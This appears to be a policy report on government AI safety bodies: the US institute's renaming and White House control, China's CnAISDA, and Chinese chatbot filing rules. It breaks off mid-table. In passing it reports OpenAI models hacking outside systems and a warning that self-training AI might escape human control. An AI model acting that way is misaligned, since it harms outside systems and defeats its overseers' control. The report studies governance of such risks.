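The US institute's foreign work changed in a similar way. Under the Biden administration it sought to write AI rules with allies, and its present mandate is to resist rules that foreign governments write. In May 2024 the Commerce Department announced that it would convene the world's AI safety institutes near San Francisco. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, wanted the rules for AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", according to the department. That excluded China by implication, so the Biden administration also mixed safety with rivalry.

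The network's first joint test, in October and November 2024, was modest. According to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three existing benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of them in fourteen languages. They knew that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish good models, but they wanted to learn how institutes in different countries could run the same test together.

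The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI attributes the new name to a shared commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven methods. A simpler explanation, compatible with that one, is that Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names.

The United States stayed in the network. NIST has publicized the network's list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI, and the members met again in Seoul in July 2026. Measurement suits American officials under the present mandate because shared testing methods do not commit anyone to regulate, and a country that helps write them can promote its own methods. Measurement is also useful for safety, because governments are unlikely to agree on when to stop a model if they cannot agree on what it can do.

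### A new label or a new purpose?

Commentators disagreed from the first week about how much the renaming changed. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's group lobbies for the institute's funding, so it had a reason to stress continuity. A month later, Carvao called the renaming "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities" away from long-term risk and public accountability. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) came closest to describing what followed, which was more attention to the potential of commercial AI and continued testing for safety and vulnerabilities.

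The institute's private work supports Carson. American companies still give its staff unusual access. To assess the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI compared it with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that are unavailable to the public and had their outer safeguards switched off. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has credited its work with NIST for insights into two new vulnerabilities. The agencies in TRAINS still test for the same dangers as in 2024.

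Carvao's reading fits the institute's published work better. Since the renaming, the public has learned much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones. That is a loss of accountability, because the 2024 reports let anyone see that jailbreaks defeated an American company's safeguards.

The new label may have saved the office, but this is a guess, since nobody can observe what the administration would have done with an institute still named for safety. The work it kept is more informative. Trump's officials rescinded Biden's order and could easily have ended the testing too. They kept the tests for hacking and for biological and chemical misuse, which is better evidence that they take those risks seriously than Biden's founding of the institute could be. They gave no comparable sign about loss of control, which the mandate does not list separately, though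 they were free to write it as they liked.

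## Who has controlled the US institute since April 2026?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has formally controlled the US institute throughout 2026, but since April White House officials have made or helped make the most important decisions about it, including who runs it and what it publishes. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ on some details.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, may have had an agreed role in managing the institute since April 2026. In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited them to co-manage it six months earlier. The Information's source was a senior Commerce Department official, who had a reason to present the arrangement as Lutnick's idea.

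### Three leaders between April and July

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, became the institute's director. The White House pushed him out four days later. The Asia Society gives his time at Anthropic as the reason. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal only partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic explains Burns's dismissal after four days better than his conflict of interest does. There is a reasonable argument against putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing the models of Anthropic and its competitors, but his last job was known when he was hired, and officials can often recuse themselves from particular decisions. If the quarrel was the reason, the White House cared more about it than about keeping an expert in the post.

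By April 23, a Commerce Department spokesman had told The Daily Signal that the institute's next director would be Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

Fall had little say in the biggest decision of his tenure, the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable in June. According to Transformer, he was briefed on what the models could do, and his staff seem to have tested Fable days before it went offline. But people closer to Trump struggled over the decision that led to the controls. One was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had been receptive to his worries about Mythos and the financial system.

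Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarizes the coverage. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation to CNBC without giving a reason. The Hill reported that the job had always been temporary, although the April statement had called Fall simply the "next Director". Some in Congress suspected that he, too, had been forced out, but no public evidence confirms this.

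Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as the institute's acting director while continuing to run NIST. In August, the nomination of a permanent director was reportedly several weeks away. In November, ABC News reported that the institute still had no permanent head, and the administration does not appear to have named one since.

### What the June instruction stopped

On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order on voluntary testing that Trump had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story, which said that Cairncross was one of the officials behind the instruction and that the institute was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White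 House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, saying that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Publication dates alone would not have revealed the pause. The institute published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1 and its next one, of GLM-5.2, on July 17. That eleven-week gap was shorter than the previous one, which lasted at least four months. The joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3 followed on July 23, so the institute published more model assessments in July than in any earlier month.

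All three of those models are Chinese. Either the pause had ended by mid-July or officials made exceptions for Chinese models, and the administration has not publicly said which. The institute has not published a separate assessment of an American model since December 2024, so the June instruction can't explain most of that gap.

CAISI did publish some results for American models, as comparisons. Its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment named GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 as the American models that GLM-5.2 had roughly matched (CAISI, 2026). Six days later, the text of the Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Officials may have become more protective of American companies, or of information about hacking. The change could also be a matter of style in a hurried report, which came out a week after Kimi K3's release.

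The institute also stopped publishing findings on Chinese censorship, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study the subject and publish "as appropriate". Its 2025 assessments of Chinese models included such findings, but its DeepSeek report of May 1 dealt with abilities and cost. The change therefore probably began before the June instruction.

The institute seems to have stopped assessing particular models, with no new assessment since Kimi K3. ABC News reported in November that it had "stopped publishing its research", but that is too broad. In October Scale AI published the chemistry benchmark it had built with the institute, and on November 24 NIST released the institute's draft guidance on measuring uplift.

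The public also lost a smaller source of information in May, when the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, the department didn't explain why. The agreements were already public knowledge, so the removal didn't protect any obvious secret.

### The requests for an explanation

The first known objection from Congress came from Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina. On June 26 he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). He sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department contains the institute, evidently because he believed that the decision belonged to the White House.

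Budd supported the NSA's part in testing and accepted that some findings might have to stay secret. He argued mainly that publication helps American researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The two assessments published in July addressed the second concern, but his letter shouldn't be credited with them, since the institute had been working on GLM-5.2 anyway.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. He asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the web page and the block on publishing. He also asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and how the department would manage the risks from them without a permanent director. Khanna wanted answers by September 1, but no reply appears to be public. When the Associated Press asked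 about the institute in November, the White House did not respond to its specific questions.

Both legislators wrote largely about China. That was probably good tactics with this administration, but it meant neither pressed for the results the public lacks most, those on American models.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, a broader group of organizations urged Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress can't sensibly write a law on reviews without seeing how the current ones work.

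### The company pact and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump then asked the companies to supervise themselves. Six of them signed the "morally binding" White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of AI safety failures. The one-page document promises controls and audits, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

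The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much the pact had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Basu also reports that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a good reason to want an auditor whom executives can't ignore.

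Basu describes no role for the institute in checking the auditors' work, though it would be an obvious candidate. Congress could create one. According to Transformer, the draft Great American AI Act would have the institute license and oversee private auditors, and would require frontier companies to use a licensed one. The companies wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. He gave it the task of keeping America ahead in AI and protecting the interests of all Americans, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a team of four led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton also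 became Trump's AI czar, a job vacant since Sacks left it in March.

Clayton can presumably draw on classified expertise that the institute lacks. But Trump's announcement put American leadership first and did not mention testing. It is also unclear whether Clayton has any authority over the institute. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks joined after leaving the czar's job.

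### The move toward the White House

The Information reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The institute has perhaps a few dozen employees, so three senior officials are a large part of its leadership.

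The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on November 8, in the story carried by ABC News. Two former government officials said that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story did not identify. Both reports may describe the same arrangement, which could have changed between October and November or never have been written down.

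The institute is still legally part of NIST, which was issuing its documents as late as the end of November. An informal reporting line is harder for Congress to oversee than a formal one. If a finding disappeared, Lutnick could say that the White House had handled it, and Kratsios and Cairncross could point out that the institute belongs to Commerce.

### Rank and money, or a hand on the findings

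In June, the institute's staff had technical knowledge of Fable but almost no influence over what happened to it. Supporters of the move can argue that an expert who reports to Kratsios is more likely to be present when the next such decision is made. ABC News also mentions the hope that closeness to Trump would bring the institute more money.

White House involvement has not brought the institute more money so far. Its allocation was still $10 million in November, about seven months after Lutnick reportedly invited the White House in. This is only weak evidence that more money won't come, because Congress controls appropriations and has not settled the fiscal 2027 budget. Kratsios did tell Congress in July that the institute would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop.

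Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. But the fear that findings will be withheld has some basis, because the staff would now report to a group that includes an official who reportedly helped to stop their publications.

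Britain's experience suggests that closeness to political leaders is not a danger by itself. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than its American counterpart. Yet it still publishes its findings, including its own hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026 and unflattering findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none credited to the US institute.

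Some members of Congress want to put the institute elsewhere. The House bill that would write it into law also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, and lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives. They argue partly that Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth may conflict with safety. The White House might face the same conflict, given Trump's emphasis on American dominance.

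### Three explanations for the secrecy

The halt to publication may mean that officials had begun to take AI seriously as a security matter. According to Gizmodo, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that models like Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Governments don't publish everything they know about weapons, and an attacker could learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking skills which model to use and for what.

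That argument fits the July publications badly. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so a report on its hacking skills is at least as useful to a criminal as a report on a model that OpenAI can monitor and withdraw. A defender of the policy could reply that people need warning about a model nobody can recall, while the government can deal privately with an American company. That is a fair reason to delay American results until the company has fixed the problem, but not to withhold them permanently.

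The secrecy may instead protect American companies, or an administration that has praised them, from embarrassment. The different treatment of American and Chinese models fits this explanation, although it began before the June instruction.

Another possible explanation for the halt is bureaucratic rivalry. The Asia Society says Cairncross's office made "a major power play" to lead on frontier models, and the instruction came a week after an order that strengthened his position. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name the institute among the agencies developing it. Rivalry accounts for the timing of the halt better than the other two explanations, but it reveals the least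 about how worried the government is, since officials compete for prestigious subjects as well as dangerous ones.

These explanations predict different facts, some of which outsiders can already check.

| What to look for | If officials are guarding real secrets | If they are guarding companies or themselves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which results appear | One rule covers American and Chinese models | Bad results appear only for Chinese ones | Two assessments of Chinese models since June, none of American ones |
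| Who edits the reports | Security staff remove details; scientists approve the conclusions | Political appointees change the conclusions | Unknown |
| Who sees the full versions | Cleared members of Congress and the firms at risk | Only the White House and the developer | Unknown |
| What follows a bad result | The release waits, or the company fixes the flaw | Nothing changes | Officials restricted models in June, apparently with little input from the institute |
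| Money and staff | Both grow | Both stagnate, and experts leave | $10 million a year; departures and no permanent director |

Congress could fill in the two unknown rows without publishing anything dangerous. A committee could request a confidential list of every assessment the institute has finished since June, showing each one's date, its recipients, and the name of anyone who changed or blocked it.

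## What does the Chinese association do, at home and abroad?

CnAISDA mostly holds meetings. Since its launch in February 2025, it has presented an initiative in Paris and organized sessions at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. It has also reissued a set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, the only one of these activities with a mainly domestic purpose.

| Date | Activity | Main audience |
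|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Launch event and six-point initiative, Paris | Foreign |
| July 2025 | Plenary session on development and safety, Shanghai | Chinese and foreign |
| July 2025 | Revised safety commitments for AI companies | Chinese |
| July 2026 | Closed-door meeting on testing and standards, Shanghai | Chinese and foreign |

The July 2026 meeting appears to be the latest event that CnAISDA has publicized, although it may have held private ones since.

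### From Paris to Shanghai

Singer and colleagues reproduce the Paris initiative in English and Chinese. It proposes that the United Nations be the main forum for governing AI, while AI safety institutes discuss common risks and share what works. It also proposes that the international community track the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Other points cover misuse by terrorists, spending on safety research, and help for countries with less developed AI industries.

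The two versions differ on the most serious risks. The English version calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version doesn't mention thresholds and calls only for early warnings about such systems. The Chinese wording is less demanding, because a government can issue a warning without first agreeing on what counts as dangerous. The difference may only reflect a translator's choice. Neither version proposes a specific threshold or says who would issue the warnings.

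The clause on dangerous models is also hard to reconcile with Fu Ying's op-ed about the launch. Fu conceded that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. However, developers can't withdraw weights once they have published them, and many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese, so a serious effort to curb dangerous models could affect Chinese developers first.

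The launch was partly a showcase for Chinese AI. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, gives the theme as progress in AI technology and its application. More than 150 people registered on site and over 140,000 watched online. Chinese speakers discussed farming, health care and legislation. In this account, the explicit warnings about losing control of AI came from two foreign guests, Max Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation. Andrew Yao, who had warned of human elimination the previous summer, spoke of risks only in general terms.

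The discussion in Shanghai in July 2026 was more technical. According to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the same Tsinghua institute's account, more than 70 people attended. Yao named three kinds of frontier risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion (presumably a decline in people's ability to think). Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a "maturity model", a scale for rating how well developed an organization's practices are.

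Participants also discussed mutual recognition of standards, which could let one country accept safety tests carried out in another. The World AI Conference's 2025 action plan had called for shared platforms for mutually recognized tests. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organization, noted that nobody had publicly named a body to carry out the plan. CnAISDA would be a plausible candidate, but the Tsinghua account mentions no agreement.

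### The company commitments

The commitments predate CnAISDA. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, released them in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They closely resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May.

CnAISDA released a revised version of the commitments at its plenary in July 2025. The first five, on safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency about models, stayed the same. The sixth, which had covered research on frontier safety, now also covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk situations. It doesn't define the frontier risks, and it no longer mentions AI agents or robots. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international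 dialogue on AI safety.

Concordia AI lists five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications company ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. DeepSeek is one, but it did not sign the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. This is hard to reconcile with Concordia AI's description of the five as joining the original 17. The most likely explanation is that the official website combined the two rounds. If so, it would be wrong to say that 22 companies had accepted the revised text.

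It is also hard to tell whether the companies are keeping their promises. The website summarizes 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic and not very informative about individual companies. In October 2025, AI Frontiers described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide and judged that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

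CnAISDA mainly contributed its name and a prominent venue. One of its members, CAICT, launched the website with the industry alliance and had been collecting the 43 practices since March. The commitments are therefore weak evidence of what CnAISDA can get Chinese companies to do. DeepSeek also skipped the second round without public penalty.

### Signs that it faces outward

CnAISDA's name puts "safety" first only in English, but this is weaker evidence of an outward focus than it seems, because the organizers did not use that order consistently at first. The Tsinghua institute's English account of the launch has "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" in the final paragraph. If the order had been a carefully planned message for foreigners, it would probably not have varied within one page. By July 2026 the institute was consistently putting safety first.

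CnAISDA's website is better evidence. In February 2025 DigiChina found that it existed only in English and that many of its links did not work. It still had no Chinese version that October, according to AI Frontiers, though CnAISDA may have added one since. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by the American research nonprofit MIRI, cites the site's "About Us" page as accessed on April 1, 2026, so the site was online then. CnAISDA's members can reach Chinese readers through their own websites, but an organization that wanted Chinese companies to follow its advice would have good reason to publish in Chinese under its own name.

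CnAISDA's website also described its role in diplomatic terms, as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign research institutions. Xue Lan, chairing the launch, linked CnAISDA's creation to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a foreign-policy document that China's foreign ministry published in 2023. According to the July 2026 account, CnAISDA is still "representing China", but it will also advance research on testing frontier models and promote safety standards, both of which could have effects inside China.

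### Who in the government supports it?

At first, the claim of official support came only from people connected with CnAISDA. The Tsinghua account of the launch said that China's major AI research institutions had established it "under the support of the Chinese government", and Fu said much the same. At the July 2025 plenary, Huo Fupeng said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Huo directs a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official.

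Huo's appearance makes it more likely that the commission is CnAISDA's main backer, as Singer and colleagues had suggested the month before. It isn't conclusive, because officials often speak at events their agencies don't sponsor, and "the government" could mean almost any part of it. Shanghai's executive vice mayor also spoke at the plenary.

The Chinese government does not appear to have published an order founding CnAISDA. Such an order would normally name the supervising ministry and set out the new body's duties. Without one, a foreign official who reaches an understanding with CnAISDA cannot know whether any Chinese ministry will feel bound by it. Chinese leaders could also let CnAISDA lapse without repealing anything or explaining why.

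CnAISDA nevertheless very likely has some official support. It has claimed to represent China since early 2025, and no Chinese official seems to have contradicted it. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, where CnAISDA organized one of only two plenary sessions. China's ruling party closely supervises contact with foreign governments, so an unauthorized group could hardly have done this.

### Foreign institutes and the listing of BAAI

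Foreign institutes have met CnAISDA's members more often than they have worked with CnAISDA itself. Singer and colleagues report that UK AISI approached Chinese organizations and that Singapore worked with BAAI, a CnAISDA member, on red-teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses). The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, in its own tests.

Members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India attended the July 2026 meeting, as did science officials from embassies in China. It is unclear from the Tsinghua account whether any of them worked for an AI safety institute. No foreign institute appears to have announced a formal agreement or a joint test with CnAISDA, and CnAISDA does not appear to have joined the international network that left China out in 2024.

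Five days after the meeting, the British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Nothing suggests that CnAISDA took part, even though its guests had been discussing this kind of work. CnAISDA was therefore still far from sharing evaluation work with other institutes.

The Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List in March 2025, which created a further obstacle for Americans. According to AI Frontiers, the listing prohibits organizations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it, but does not forbid non-commercial contact. An American scientist can therefore sit on a panel with someone from BAAI, but giving that person unpublished testing software would be much riskier. The exact limits are unclear for a subject as technical as AI.

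The listing covers only BAAI, one of CnAISDA's eight members. But a cautious American lawyer might advise against any technical exchange in which BAAI could share the results, and joint testing requires such an exchange. Singer and colleagues also mention proposed legislation to restrict AI research with China, which could discourage Americans from working with the other seven members.

### The government talks of 2026

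Diplomats have usually led China's AI talks with other governments. The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side in the first talks with Britain, in May 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. The ministry's department for North America and Oceania was responsible for the Chinese side of the first US–China talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Asia Society reports.

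In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI after a two-year break. Neither government appears to have given CnAISDA a formal role. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the agenda and format of participation were still unclear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Axios reported in September that the US had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

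The Asia Society counts CnAISDA among the Chinese bodies with a stake in the talks. It expects any lasting arrangement to include technical channels between expert bodies, and CnAISDA could host one. But it concludes that Beijing has given no body clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. CnAISDA could therefore explain Chinese research to American officials, but could not promise them access to a Chinese model.

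People connected to CnAISDA have tried to influence the talks in other ways. Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's center at Tsinghua, proposed exchanges on safety testing and a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Concordia AI cautions that such experts do not speak for the government, though they help shape the debate in China.

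### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced it?

Around September 2025, the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new organization was "set to replace" CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Premier Li had proposed the organization that July, but few details were available.

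Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on July 16, 2026. It is headquartered in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), but no major Western democracy.

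Two days later CnAISDA held its meeting in the same city and said that it would continue to represent China in exchanges with foreign safety institutions, so the prediction has not come true so far. The two bodies also have different members and do largely different work. WAICO's members are governments, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an initiative to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries. CnAISDA consists of Chinese research institutions, and people from Britain and the United States, which have not joined WAICO, attended its meeting. An organization owned by 29 governments would also be an odd counterpart to another country's national testing institute.

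The prediction looks better as a judgment about political importance. Xi used his first keynote at the conference to promote WAICO, which he called "a major move by China", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO also has a founding agreement, which CnAISDA lacks. CnAISDA organized a plenary in 2025, while its known event in 2026 was a closed-door evening workshop. The change may reflect a loss of prominence, or just a preference for private technical discussions.

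WAICO could still take over some of CnAISDA's work if WAICO begins writing standards for testing AI models. Graylin and colleagues advise countries outside WAICO to seek a technical role in that work. For now, CnAISDA is more useful to China than WAICO is for talking to countries that distrust WAICO.

### Can it change policy at home?

Although CnAISDA is outward-facing, it can influence domestic policy through its members and experts, some of whom already advise the government. Singer and colleagues expect its real effect to come from the political capital that these people and institutions gained from its launch. Representing China abroad may also create some pressure at home. Foreign counterparts will ask what tests China performs, and officials who want a respectable answer have a reason to fund them.

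Members can use CnAISDA's events to raise subjects that Chinese regulators have tended to neglect. At the 2025 plenary, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considers the warning significant because of CAICT's role in testing, standards and policy advice.

China's leaders have also begun to sound more like CnAISDA. In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. In July 2026 Xi went further, speaking publicly about loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of that risk specifically for AI.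 Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

The timing is consistent with CnAISDA's influence but doesn't prove it. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who is not one of CnAISDA's known leaders, briefed the Politburo at the 2025 session. Three months later he warned that AI in charge of its own training might escape human control, so the leadership may have heard about the danger from him. The similar wording is weak evidence, because Chinese officials also use phrases like "early warning" for floods and epidemics. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, offers a simpler explanation: Chinese models had come close to the frontier, so their dangers no longer seemed distant.

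The government's standards also come from outside CnAISDA. The standards committee TC260 released the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. It has "a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks" than the first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Geopolitechs thought that much of the academic debate on AI governance had little effect on policy. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports, though a security ministry has its own reasons to want one.

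Other evidence suggests that concern about loss of control has not spread far. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. At the 2026 conference, Alvin Graylin heard from people close to Chinese regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. AI companies mostly treated it as complying with rules.

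Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, was more optimistic. He thought Xi's speech showed that China's safety community should now be taken seriously, and he reported a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". The two accounts are compatible, since Graylin and colleagues also found that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. The people who attend CnAISDA's meetings may have changed their minds sooner than the companies and regulators who would have to act.

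No Chinese rule appears to have adopted one of CnAISDA's proposals, and no regulator appears to have publicly relied on its advice. Either would be much better evidence of influence than similar language in a speech. The early-warning thresholds would be the natural proposal to adopt first, but CnAISDA does not appear to have published any of its own almost two years after proposing them in Paris.

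## Who tests and regulates frontier AI in China?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, can block an AI service from launching to the Chinese public. Neither CnAISDA nor the US institute has that power. But the CAC reviews AI services mainly for the content of their answers. Most official work on frontier risk happens in a standards committee that writes guidance and in research bodies that test models but can't order companies to change them.

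### How a chatbot gets approval

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued interim rules on generative AI, which took effect that August. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as almost any public chatbot could, the company must assess the service's security and file with the CAC.

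Officials call the process for releasing a chatbot filing, not licensing, but a company must complete it before it can lawfully open the chatbot to the public. The company tests the service itself or hires someone else to do it, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Staff there review the results and try out the service, and the national office makes the final decision. An app built on a model that has already been through filing faces a lighter procedure. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

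Testers look for 31 risks, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, listed in a technical document in February 2024.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subverting the state, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets |
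| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy or reputation |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive uses | 2 | Wrong medical information |

The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all questions about politics.

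Only about a quarter of the 31 risks fall under socialist values, and not all of those are political. But the forbidden questions all come from the top two groups in the table, so politics counts for more in the test than its share of the 31 risks.

The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with biological or chemical weapons, though the entry on terrorism might cover some requests for help with such weapons. TC260 turned the document into a national standard in 2025, and Concordia AI found that China's first national standards on AI security still focused on current harms rather than frontier risks.

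### What the filing rules leave out

The rules cover services rather than models. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek argued that this helps innovation because research and the open-source release of models are exempt. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they also acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models and suggested more caution with frontier ones.

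The exemption leaves a large gap because China's leading developers publish their models' weights. Most of these developers also run chatbots in China, so the CAC probably sees some version of their best models. But it reviews a service with the company's filters in place, and people who download the weights get the model without those filters.

The rules also don't require companies to look for dangerous abilities. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one of the two best-known proposals for a Chinese AI law, has said that frontier AI regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming. Zhang, quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), said it depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."

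In October 2025, lawmakers added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, promising better monitoring and evaluation of risks, but Concordia AI found that it created no new binding duties for developers. The CAC hasn't hurried to issue more binding rules either. Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has kept its influence through TC260, which revises its guidance every year.

### Frontier risk in TC260's framework

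TC260 published that guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, on September 9, 2024, and has issued a new version each September since.

| Version | On loss of control | On weapons |
|---|---|---|
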